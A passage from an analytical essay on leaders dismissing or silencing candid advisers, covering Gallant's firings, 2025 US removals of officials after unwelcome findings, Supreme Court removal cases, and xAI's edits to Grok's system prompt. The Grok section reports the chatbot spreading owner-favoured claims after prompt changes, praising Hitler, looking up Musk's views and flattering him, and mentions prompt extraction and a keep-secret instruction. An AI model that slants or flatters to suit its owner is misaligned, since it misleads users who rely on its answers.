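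- **The hostages.** Netanyahu wanted continued military pressure on Hamas. Gallant thought that the fighting had already made at least a temporary deal possible. He called the return of the hostages achievable through "painful compromises that Israel can bear", in the translation published in Asianet Newsable's *Why Netanyahu fired Israel Defense Minister Gallant*.
- **An inquiry.** He wanted an official commission to investigate the political and security failures of 7 October, although he accepted responsibility for the defence establishment's own part in them.

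People protested across the country again, but no general strike followed. Israel Katz, the foreign minister and a longtime ally of Netanyahu, became defence minister.

### Why the second dismissal stood

The public learned of each dismissal the evening it happened, so visibility can't explain the difference between them. The political risk to Netanyahu changed, probably in large part because of the votes in parliament. In 2023 he held 64 seats and would have lost his majority if four members had defected, and several members of his own party were wavering. In 2024 he risked losing the ultra-Orthodox members' support if he kept Gallant, who opposed the draft exemption. The New Arab's *Why Netanyahu sacked Gallant* cites reports that one of Netanyahu's top aides told coalition leaders the dismissal cleared the way for the exemption bill. In that position, a leader may gain more support in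 parliament than he loses by removing a candid minister.

Replacing a defence minister in the middle of a war is hard to justify, and many Israelis objected. But the war also made it harder to repeat the strike that had worked in 2023, because a union that shut the airport and the hospitals while soldiers were fighting on several fronts would have had to defend itself against the charge of helping the enemy.

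Gallant's views were also well known months before his dismissal in November 2024, whereas in March 2023 he was dismissed a day after becoming the first senior Likud politician to speak against the judicial plan. CTV News' *Netanyahu fires Israeli defence minister Yoav Gallant after months of clashes* cites Israeli media reports from August 2024 that he had called Netanyahu's goal of "absolute victory" in Gaza "nonsense" in a parliamentary committee. He had also voted in cabinet against keeping troops on the border between Gaza and Egypt, and he called it a "moral disgrace" to put control of that border ahead of a hostage deal.

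Both warnings concerned decisions the government had not yet made, but the public had more power to influence the one in 2023. Parliament was due to vote on the judges bill that week, and Netanyahu could satisfy the strikers with a single speech. In 2024, the protesters who wanted the hostages back were asking for something that also required Hamas's agreement. Israel could decide on conscription and the inquiry alone, but each was a separate demand.

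Netanyahu may also have learned from 2023. In 2024 he acted on a day when foreign attention was elsewhere, had a successor ready, and gave a reason that sounded like a matter of national security. Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered. The strike and the coalition's votes seem the most important, because they were what could have stopped him governing in 2023.

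### Netanyahu's case

A prime minister has a good argument for choosing a defence minister he trusts. The minister passes the cabinet's decisions to the army, and if he contradicts them in public, officers and foreign governments may be unsure which policy is in force. Voters had given the coalition its majority, and a minister who cannot accept its decisions can resign and campaign against them. Netanyahu said that in wartime, "more than ever, full trust is required".

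On this view, Netanyahu was punishing Gallant for speaking publicly rather than for being candid. The events of 2023 partly support this, since Gallant kept his post after his private warning on Thursday and lost it a day after his public one. But the private warning hadn't changed the policy, and a minister who is allowed to be candid only in private, without effect, may reasonably conclude that he has to go public.

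The complaint about publicity is weaker for 2024. Gallant made the "nonsense" remark behind closed doors, and Netanyahu himself publicised the quarrel with a press statement accusing him of adopting an "anti-Israel narrative". Lost trust also seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Distal Atbaryan was right, Netanyahu had already lost all faith in Gallant in March 2023, yet he then ran a war with him for more than a year. He may have regained some trust in Gallant and lost it again. Or he may have kept a minister he distrusted for as long as removing him looked too politically damaging, which is how the restraint on punishing candour works.

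Lost trust is a convenient reason for a principal to give because nobody can check it. A court could ask whether Cox had committed an "extraordinary impropriety", but no court or parliament can prove that a prime minister still trusts his minister.

### What happens to governments when ministers go

Political scientists have used larger numbers of cases to test whether governments suffer or benefit when a minister leaves. The best-known work, Dewan and Dowding's *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity* (2005), used British data. The difficulty was that ministers may be most likely to resign over the worst scandals, which also do the most harm in the polls, so a simple comparison could make resignations look damaging even if they helped.

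They dealt with this by using the minister's age as a statistical instrument, something that affects whether a minister resigns but has no effect of its own on the government's popularity. Suppose, for illustration, that older ministers resign more readily. If governments then recovered better when the minister in trouble was older, the resignations would be the likely cause, because voters have little reason to care about the minister's age. But older ministers may also be better known, so that a scandal about them does more damage, and age would then affect the polls other than through resignations.

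Dewan and Dowding estimated that resignations have a corrective effect. Once they allowed for the harm done by the scandal itself, a government's popularity rose after the minister left. This doesn't mean that a government gains overall from a scandal and a resignation. On a London School of Economics blog in 2011, Dewan made the more modest claim that scandals hurt governments in the short term, but hurt them less if the minister goes.

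Evidence from other countries is mixed. González-Bustamante studied 124 governments in 12 presidential democracies, also using instrumental variables, and estimated that dismissing a minister who had faced calls to resign raised the president's approval by nine points. The effect appeared only in coalition governments, where a president can more easily shift the blame to another party, and it faded with time. Byrne (2011), in *Responsiveness in Canadian Federal Ministerial Resignations*, found no significant relationship in Canada between 1945 and 2011, but thought he might have had too few cases. He also used ordinary regressions, without the correction based on ministers' ages that the British study used.

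We can learn little from this research about ministers dismissed for candour, because the researchers studied public controversies over ministers. Dewan defines a resignation controversy as any issue over which someone has seriously called for the minister to resign. If a prime minister drops a colleague in a routine reshuffle after an unwelcome private memo, and nobody has called for her resignation, the case never enters the data. *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure* (Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding, 2009), a related study of British ministers from 1945 to 1997, uses the number of resignation calls as a measure of individual performance. A minister whose honest warning provoked such calls would count as having performed badly.

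The corrective effect also presumably depends on voters blaming the minister. In March 2023 the crowds were angry with Netanyahu for dismissing Gallant, so the British result gives no reason to expect a recovery in the polls. It may be more relevant to Netanyahu's 2024 statement, which presented the disagreement as misconduct that had helped the enemy. A leader who can persuade voters that a candid minister was disloyal might get some of the benefit of removing a disgraced one.

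Dewan's blog post also raises a longer-term drawback. He wrote it after the British defence secretary, Liam Fox, resigned over a scandal involving his friend Adam Werritty. Fox had challenged powerful interests in the armed forces, and some people might see the scandal as a smear campaign provoked by his radicalism. Dewan suggested that other ministers might then learn to "keep their heads down", so a prime minister who wants bold ministers may have to protect them when scandals arise. This was his interpretation of one case, not a statistical result, but it describes the deterrent effect, which polls of the government's popularity would not measure.

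## American officials removed after unwelcome findings, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, during Trump's second term, his administration removed several officials soon after they or their staff had produced a finding that contradicted him. These officials had much less protection than Cox, who had a regulation behind him, or Gallant, whose union could close the airport in 2023. They are better examples of candid advisers than Cox or Comey because their job was to establish facts for the government.

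### Venezuela and the National Intelligence Council

The National Intelligence Council combines intelligence from American agencies into assessments for the White House. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua without the usual legal process. He claimed the gang was carrying out an invasion overseen by Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 7 April the council's analysts concluded that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States, according to Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body*. FBI analysts partly disagreed, which gave the administration some support. They thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate in order to destabilise other countries.

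The Washington Post reported in April that the assessment existed, and in early May the government released a declassified copy in response to a freedom of information request. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, five weeks after the analysts had finished the memo but only about a week after its release. Netanyahu had also announced Gallant's dismissal in 2023 after the public warning rather than the private one, but Gallant had chosen to go on television, whereas Collins and Langan-Riekhof had not published anything.

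Gabbard's office told the AP that she had fired Collins and Langan-Riekhof for opposing Trump, but gave no examples. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" who had politicised intelligence. New administrations often replace senior officials, but both had more than 25 years of intelligence experience and had served presidents of both parties. The New York Times later reported that Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked for the draft memo to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Trump or Gabbard. The final version still contradicted Trump.

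Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, intelligence staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on analysis that suited the president's agenda. His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, accused Gabbard of purging officials over an inconvenient report. The office of the Senate committee's Republican chairman did not respond to Nextgov. Republicans controlled both houses, so the Democrats could not call hearings or demand documents. Neither news report named a successor.

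### The jobs figures of 1 August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that measures American employment and prices, estimated that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. A few hours later, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed on social media, without giving evidence, that the figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad.

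Outsiders could check this reason better than the one Gabbard's office gave. The bureau revises its estimates every month because some employers return their survey forms late. The commissioner doesn't compile the figures and sees them only after the staff have finished. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

Trump may still have believed what he wrote, and so thought he was removing a dishonest official rather than punishing candour. But a principal who assumes that unwelcome figures must be false will remove candid advisers anyway, with the same selection effect.

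Several Republican senators, including Thom Tillis and Rand Paul, publicly questioned the dismissal. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer 86 to 8 in January 2024, with JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, voting for her. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on the day of the dismissal, but investors were already reacting to weak jobs figures and new tariffs when the news broke that afternoon, so it is unclear how much of the fall the dismissal caused.

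Replacing McEntarfer took more than a year. Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting commissioner. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, the chief economist of the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau's figures, but the White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025 after economists and commentators across the political spectrum objected. Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the bureau as an economist in 2015, took office as commissioner on 11 August 2026.

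Removing McEntarfer did not improve the numbers. In the next monthly report, on 5 September, the bureau's staff put August job growth at 22,000 and revised June's small gain to a loss. More than 2,000 people work at the bureau, and many of them know the fixed procedure that produces the monthly estimate, so a new commissioner who wanted better figures would need a lot of cooperation.

### The general and the Iranian nuclear sites

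In June 2025 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme "completely and fully obliterated". In a preliminary assessment that was leaked to the press, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. On 22 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's director, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, according to the Marshall Independent's *Hegseth fires general*. The agency's deputy director, Christine Bordine, became acting director.

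The Pentagon gave no reason for the firing, and neither did the anonymous sources who confirmed it. On the same day Hegseth removed the chief of the Navy Reserve and the admiral in charge of the Navy's special forces, neither of whom had any evident part in the Iran assessment. A defence secretary could reasonably blame an agency head for a leak, or think the analysts had done poor work, but Hegseth did not publicly claim either.

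Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, called it "perhaps unsurprising" that Kruse's removal came soon after an assessment contradicting the president. Himes asked the administration to show why it had fired Kruse and said people could otherwise only assume a political motive. Both men inferred a motive from the timing.

### How much the dates can prove

The evidence of motive is strongest for McEntarfer, because Trump himself tied her dismissal to the figures, though it is uncertain whether he really thought them false. For the council's leaders, the evidence is the timing of their dismissal, the complaint about politicised intelligence, which presumably referred at least partly to the memo, and Kent's request for a rewrite. The evidence for Kruse is well short of what a court would want. He was fired two months after the assessment, which was known to have angered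 Trump, but the assessment can't explain the two other firings that day.

An analyst only has to think it fairly likely that Kruse lost his job over Iran for it to affect how she words her next assessment. The Marshall Independent's report suggested that the firings could chill dissent and signal that officials should not reach conclusions at odds with Trump's interests. Hegseth's silence about the reason may have strengthened that effect. If he had fired Kruse for, say, mishandling classified documents, and had said so, careful analysts could have relaxed.

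### Inspectors general and the thirty-day notice

The law did require the president to explain the removal of inspectors general, who investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside government departments and report to both their department's head and Congress. Since 2008, presidents have had to give both houses of Congress their reasons in writing 30 days before removing an inspector general.

Trump gave the required 30 days' notice in 2020 when he removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had passed on the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump wrote that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Atkinson, a reason nobody could check, and put him on leave for the 30 days. Congress tightened the law in 2022. The president must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", and can place an inspector general on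 leave during the notice period only in limited circumstances. American rules also require listed companies to report the dismissal of an auditor and any recent disagreements with it, as a later section explains.

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities and without notifying Congress beforehand. He was probably not reacting to any particular finding, since he removed so many at once, including some of his own first-term appointees. The February dismissal of Paul Martin, inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, looks more like a reaction. It came a day after his office warned that staff cuts had made it hard to oversee $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid.

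Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had long championed inspectors general, joined the Democrat Dick Durbin in asking Trump for the detailed reasons for the dismissals. Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 the federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. In 1973 Gesell had likewise ruled a dismissal illegal without reinstating the official.

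The inspectors general won their judgment eight months after losing their posts. A rule requiring delay and explanation is most useful before a dismissal takes effect, while Congress can still object and the official can still answer. If the president ignores the rule and no court reinstates the official, he avoids both requirements, and the official is left with only a judge's finding that the president acted illegally.

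### *Trump v. Slaughter*

No such notice rule covered Collins, Langan-Riekhof, McEntarfer or Kruse, and no law limited their removal to cases of misconduct. Congress had given stronger protection to the members of many independent commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The president could remove the FTC's five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

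In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal in the FTC's statute. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the statute's limit on removal after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner in a one-line letter.

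On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued roughly that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs officers because he cannot carry out all the laws alone, but the power they use is his. If he can't remove them, Roberts reasoned, they can use it against his wishes, and voters no longer know whom to hold responsible. He borrowed James Madison's 1789 image of a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officer up to the president, and from the president to the people.

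He added that officials who are independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. He also quoted President Ulysses Grant, who asked what faith an executive could put in officials forced upon him. Netanyahu made much the same argument for removing Gallant.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that a government needs continuity and impartial administration as well as accountability to the president, and that Congress had long balanced these needs against one another. She argued that the president already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since he chose its chair, shaped its budget, and could remove commissioners who neglected their duties, and that its priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

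Sotomayor also quoted two nineteenth-century warnings about advice. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, feared that an unrestrained removal power would turn officers into the president's tools and deter people "of high and honourable minds" from serving. Senator Daniel Webster predicted in 1835 that such a power would breed "complaisance" and "gross adulation". Both warnings resemble the deterrent and selection effects. The majority pointed out that Webster still accepted the president's power as settled law, then and 15 years later.

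Both sides seem partly right, and which argument matters more probably depends on the official's job. A commissioner who sues companies is using public power, and voters have a fair claim to some control over her through the president they elected. A statistician or an intelligence analyst mainly supplies facts, and voters need some of those facts to judge the president. If he can remove whoever counts the jobs because he dislikes the count, he gains some influence over the evidence voters use to judge him. The accountability argument also depends on voters knowing what the president did. They could hold Trump responsible for firing McEntarfer because he announced it and gave a reason, but they have little information about Kruse's removal.

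The majority left some room for protecting people who only report. Roberts contrasted the power to bring lawsuits with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which the Court had earlier said could count as assistance to Congress, and he wrote that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own functions. An office that reports to Congress, such as the Congressional Budget Office, therefore looks fairly safe, but this reasoning does little to protect an adviser whose job is to inform the president.

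It is unclear how far the ruling reaches below the top of an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not address "inferior officers", who work under a presidential appointee, and that the decision may affect the job security of ordinary civil servants. The law firm Jones Day takes the view in its summary, *SCOTUS*, that the ruling can be used to argue for presidential control over both groups. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad", although other precedents still protect federal workers.

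Cox was an official of this lower kind. If an attorney general issued the same regulation today, a president could argue that the Constitution lets him dismiss the special prosecutor directly despite the regulation. Courts might reject that argument, since the older cases that allowed such protection still stand, but the prosecutor could not count on winning as easily as the plaintiffs did in 1973.

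### *Trump v. Cook* and the price of touching the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected another official, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Trump had been demanding that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lower interest rates. On 25 August 2025 he notified Cook that he was removing her, citing an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", and Cook went to court.

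In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) five justices, with Roberts again writing, refused to let Trump remove her while her case continued. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority both times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court reached three main conclusions:

1. Judges can review whether the president had cause, and can keep a governor in office while they do so.
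2. Before removing a governor the president must give her notice and a chance to respond, and Trump had not done this properly.
3. Congress may protect the governors in this way, because the Federal Reserve follows a tradition of central banks free of presidential control that goes back to the First Bank of the United States, which the first Congress created.

The law firm Paul Weiss quotes the minimum procedure as some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond to it, and a deadline for responding. Written submissions may be enough. The president must still state a reason that somebody else can test. The Court added that the reason must concern the governor's unfitness and cannot be a wish for a "more congenial" replacement. Nobody has yet decided whether Cook did what Trump alleged, or whether it would be sufficient cause.

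Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The historical argument for treating the Federal Reserve differently is disputable, and the Court's minority in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should qualify. Kavanaugh had a more practical concern. He feared that even temporary doubt about the central bank's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. Investors who suspect that a president controls interest rates can sell US government bonds the same day, but few people can put comparable pressure on a president who fires an intelligence analyst.

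### Silencing someone without a dismissal

A principal can also suppress an official's findings without removing the official. In 2003 Richard Foster, the chief actuary for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, estimated that a proposed drug benefit would cost far more than the roughly $400 billion its supporters were citing. His superior, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire him if he gave his figures to Congress. Congress passed the law that November without seeing them, and the press revealed the threat the following March. Foster kept his job throughout, so the press had no removal to report during those months.

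Reassignment leaves a little more evidence. In January 2025 the Justice Department moved several senior career lawyers, some of them national security specialists, to a new group focused on cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Reassigned lawyers keep their salaries, and the department can say it needs good people there. These lawyers often resign, and their departures look voluntary.

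A principal can exclude an adviser from meetings by leaving her off the invitation. In intelligence work he can also withdraw her security clearance, after which she can't legally read the documents under discussion. The Marshall Independent reported that the administration stripped clearances from another group of current and former national security officials the same week Hegseth fired Kruse.

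Moving an office can have a similar effect to dismissing its leaders. While Gabbard was firing the heads of the National Intelligence Council, she was moving the council and the staff who prepare the president's daily intelligence brief from the CIA to buildings she controlled. The AP noted that this would give her more direct control over the brief, and that her office would have to move or rebuild the equipment and staffing that the CIA had provided. She may well have had ordinary administrative reasons, since she was consolidating other operations too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a move is a routine reorganisation or an attempt to separate analysts from colleagues who would back them up.

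Leaving a post vacant removes the need to silence anyone. When the Court decided *Slaughter*, the FTC had only two of its five commissioners, both Republicans. The law forbids any party to hold more than three seats, but that limit doesn't require a president to fill the rest, so the members who would have written dissents were absent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are present.

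These methods resemble changing an AI adviser's instructions in one way, because the official still appears to be in place while the principal hears something different. But people are harder to silence completely. Foster and some of his colleagues knew what had happened to him, and the public eventually found out.

### Visible and cheap

In 2025, reporters covered the firings of McEntarfer, Kruse and the council's leaders within about a day, and members of Congress responded almost at once. The firings were nearly as visible as Cox's, but Trump faced much milder consequences than Nixon had.

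One reason is that Trump did not need reluctant officials to carry out the dismissals. Nixon had to go through Richardson and Ruckelshaus, and their refusals turned a dismissal into a crisis. Gabbard and Hegseth did the firing themselves. The opposition also controlled Congress in 1973 but not in 2025, and most voters had presumably never heard of the National Intelligence Council. Since 29 June 2026, many commissioners who might once have won a lawsuit have had little chance of winning.

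The president's other setbacks came where another body could still refuse him something. The Senate's power over appointments probably helps explain why Trump ended up with a career economist in McEntarfer's post instead of Antoni. Cook was still a governor ten months after Trump told her he was removing her. A president may also get less accurate estimates if analysts start to shade them towards what he has already said, but he would find this hard to notice, and it is unlikely to restrain him much.

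When a dismissal does a leader this little harm, he may benefit from the publicity. The country learned something damaging about Nixon when he dismissed Cox. After the 2025 dismissals, analysts in 18 intelligence agencies learned what had happened to colleagues whose findings contradicted the president, while only a few of them would have heard about a quiet reassignment.

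## Grok: answers changed by rewriting instructions

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly rewrote the instructions (the system prompt) of its chatbot, Grok, sometimes soon after Musk had complained about an answer. Grok mostly answers users of his social network, X, so it is not his adviser in the way Gallant was Netanyahu's. But Musk reads the answers, dislikes some of them and owns the company that writes the instructions, so he can respond as a principal would. The case is unusually easy to follow, because people question Grok in public and, for part of that year, anyone could read its instructions.

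### An instruction in February

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed the company. Some said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. An xAI cofounder, Igor Babuschkin, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". The company added a line to the prompt that kept Grok off the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). In other conversations Grok named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation.

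Users then found the instruction to ignore sources saying Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin said xAI left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do. The prompt included an instruction never to display it, which he said was meant to keep Grok from printing it by accident. Outsiders therefore had to rely on someone getting Grok to repeat its instructions accurately.

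Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, a rival company, and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk had not been involved at any point (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company did not name the employee, so reporters couldn't ask for the employee's account. In 2017 the White House also tried to pass off a president's decision as a subordinate's, but the subordinate, Rosenstein, was publicly known and could threaten to contradict it.

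xAI withdrew the line as soon as users objected, yet the answer changed anyway. When The Decoder asked again in April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that the biggest spreader of misinformation was hard to identify, and rewording the question made no difference. The reporter suspected a deliberate change. An edited prompt, further training or different search results could each have produced it, and this time users had no offending line to point to.

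### South Africa and the published prompts

Early on 14 May someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours the bot answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk has often promoted similar claims, which courts and human rights groups dispute. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone then deleted many of the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

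In its eventual statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. xAI did not say who had made the change or quote the new text. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code with a dated record of each edit, to introduce stricter checks, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night.

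Publishing the instructions made later edits much easier to see, because users no longer had to get the chatbot to reveal the text. But xAI had made the promise to calm a scandal, and could stop publishing at any time.

### The edits of July

In June Musk objected to Grok's answer that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that the answer was accurate and that the pattern had held since at least 2001. This is the closest Grok's case comes to punishing candour, because people could check the unwelcome answer against evidence.

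By about 6 July xAI had given Grok new instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Grok was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. When The New York Times later tested the July instructions, Grok answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents".

A second change was an accident, by xAI's account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a code update late on 7 July brought discarded instructions back into the bot on X, where they stayed for 16 hours until the company switched the bot off. During that time Grok praised Hitler. xAI's engineers then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduced their findings. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who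 are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Outsiders could read the 6 July edit on GitHub, but not the line about causing offence.

xAI apologised and took back its permission for politically incorrect answers. It issued fresh instructions on 11 July and restored the permission on 15 July.

### One question, asked twice

On Thursday 10 July a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest current threat to Western civilisation and say how to reduce it. Latin Times (2025) reproduced Grok's answer, "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation". Grok cited the World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks, a list by the political analyst Ian Bremmer and several government threat assessments. Its remedies included better media education, stronger democratic institutions and regulation of social media and AI platforms,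 categories that include Musk's X and Grok.

Musk replied to the user the same day. He apologised for "this idiotic response" and said he would fix it in the morning, without saying what was wrong with it.

By the next morning, Grok's answer to the question was low fertility rates, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), which cites the Times's reporting. The Daily Beast reports that Musk had previously named declining birthrates as one of the greatest threats to civilisation, along with empathy and Democratic state judges. The question asks for a judgment, so neither answer is simply correct. But Grok had based its first answer on published assessments, and Musk gave no argument against them.

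It is harder to say how the answer changed. The 11 July instructions told Grok to act more independently and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. None of the wording that reporters quoted mentions fertility. eWeek says that xAI had also told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but The Decoder found no instruction in Grok 4's published prompt to consider his opinions. I suspect that the new wording made Grok rely less on the reports it had cited, and that it found Musk's views by searching X, as it already did on contentious subjects. Chance could also have contributed.

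### Rerunning the old instructions

The New York Times examined thousands of Grok's answers rather than relying on single ones like these. It repeatedly put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the connection for outside software. With each set of questions it supplied a system prompt that xAI had used at a particular date, so reporters could see how Grok answered under its May instructions, its early July instructions and so on.

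Under the 11 July instructions, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the summary in FlowingData. Grok's position did not change on at most six questions. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that answers moved sharply left just after xAI's first fix for the Hitler posts, and that this shift reversed within days.

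If xAI wanted to move Grok right on everything, it largely failed on social issues. "It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, noting that Grok still criticised Musk every day. A general instruction such as "be politically incorrect" affects thousands of subjects that its author never considered, so an owner who edits this way risks a public embarrassment like the one of 8 July.

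The Times could recreate Grok's May instructions months later because xAI had published its prompts and its API accepted prompts from outsiders. Without the published prompts, the Times would have had to ask its 41 questions in May, before anyone knew that the answers would be worth comparing. Nobody could have run the same test on ChatGPT or Gemini, because OpenAI and Google kept their prompts secret.

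If users saw Grok's answer on taxes move right between May and July, the Times's test can't show how much of the shift came from new instructions and how much from further training. If the Times ran every prompt on the same model, the differences it found came from the prompts, and the test couldn't detect any retraining in those months. If it used a newer model for the later prompts, the differences could have come from the prompts, the retraining, or both. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period that mattered most.

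One comparison does support the view that the prompts were largely responsible. The Decoder reported that Grok's business version, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Even this version may have included some of xAI's wording. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that by November 2025 xAI's GitHub page included text that the company inserted ahead of API requests, and xAI may already have been inserting such text in the summer.

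### Truth-seeking, and Musk's own opinions

xAI says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and its prospectus defines truth-seeking as the relentless pursuit of objective truth from evidence and logic, in the text that ChainCatcher reposted. On this account the edits were corrections. There is something to be said for it, because studies have found that most leading chatbots lean left on political tests. If they do, moving Grok to the right could make it more accurate on some subjects, and a resemblance to ChatGPT doesn't prove neutrality.

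The way xAI chose what to correct weakens this defence. It changed the answer on political violence after Musk objected, although several studies supported the original answer. A company looking for left-wing bias could have tested Grok on questions with known answers and edited it where it was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, but Musk had publicly promised at least two of them.

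Complaints that Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions led to one correction in the opposite direction. When asked to choose between Israel and Palestine in one word, Grok had looked up what Musk had written about the conflict. In tests by the news agency AFP, reported by SpaceDaily, it answered a question about New York's mayoral election by writing that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". AFP also found that Grok didn't mention Musk in most of its answers.

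No published instruction told Grok to do this, so reading the prompt would not have revealed it. Users found it in the reasoning log that Grok displayed. xAI explained on 15 July that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for its maker's. The company added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) linked to the edit, so readers could check the company's statement against it.

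Grok's answers still flattered its owner, Elon Musk, after the instruction. Grok later rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*. Nobody has shown that xAI intended this, and a model can learn to favour its maker from its training data.

### What the edits cost Musk

xAI quickly reversed the February instruction, the South African one and the discarded lines of 7 July. It had disowned all three as the work of an unauthorised employee or a faulty update. It treated its deliberate edits differently. It withdrew the permission for politically incorrect answers for about a week and then brought it back, while the press was still covering the Hitler posts. Critics could apparently get a change undone when the company was willing to call it a mistake.

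The political edits drew widespread criticism but seem to have done little further damage. Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation in July 2025, and a court restricted access to Grok's content, because Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, eWeek reported. Those insults came from the same episode as the Hitler posts.

There is no sign of a boycott in the usage figures, though without a comparable count from before the edits, we can't tell whether some people left. About 117 million people a month were using Grok in March 2026, roughly 21% of X's users, according to Social Media Today. Only about 1.9 million were paying, according to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*, a summary of the prospectus. The Pentagon has also added Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI service, which a later section describes.

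Revenue is weaker, but the edits to Grok's instructions probably explain little of that. The unit that combines X and xAI brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Many advertisers left soon after Musk bought Twitter in 2022, well before Grok existed.

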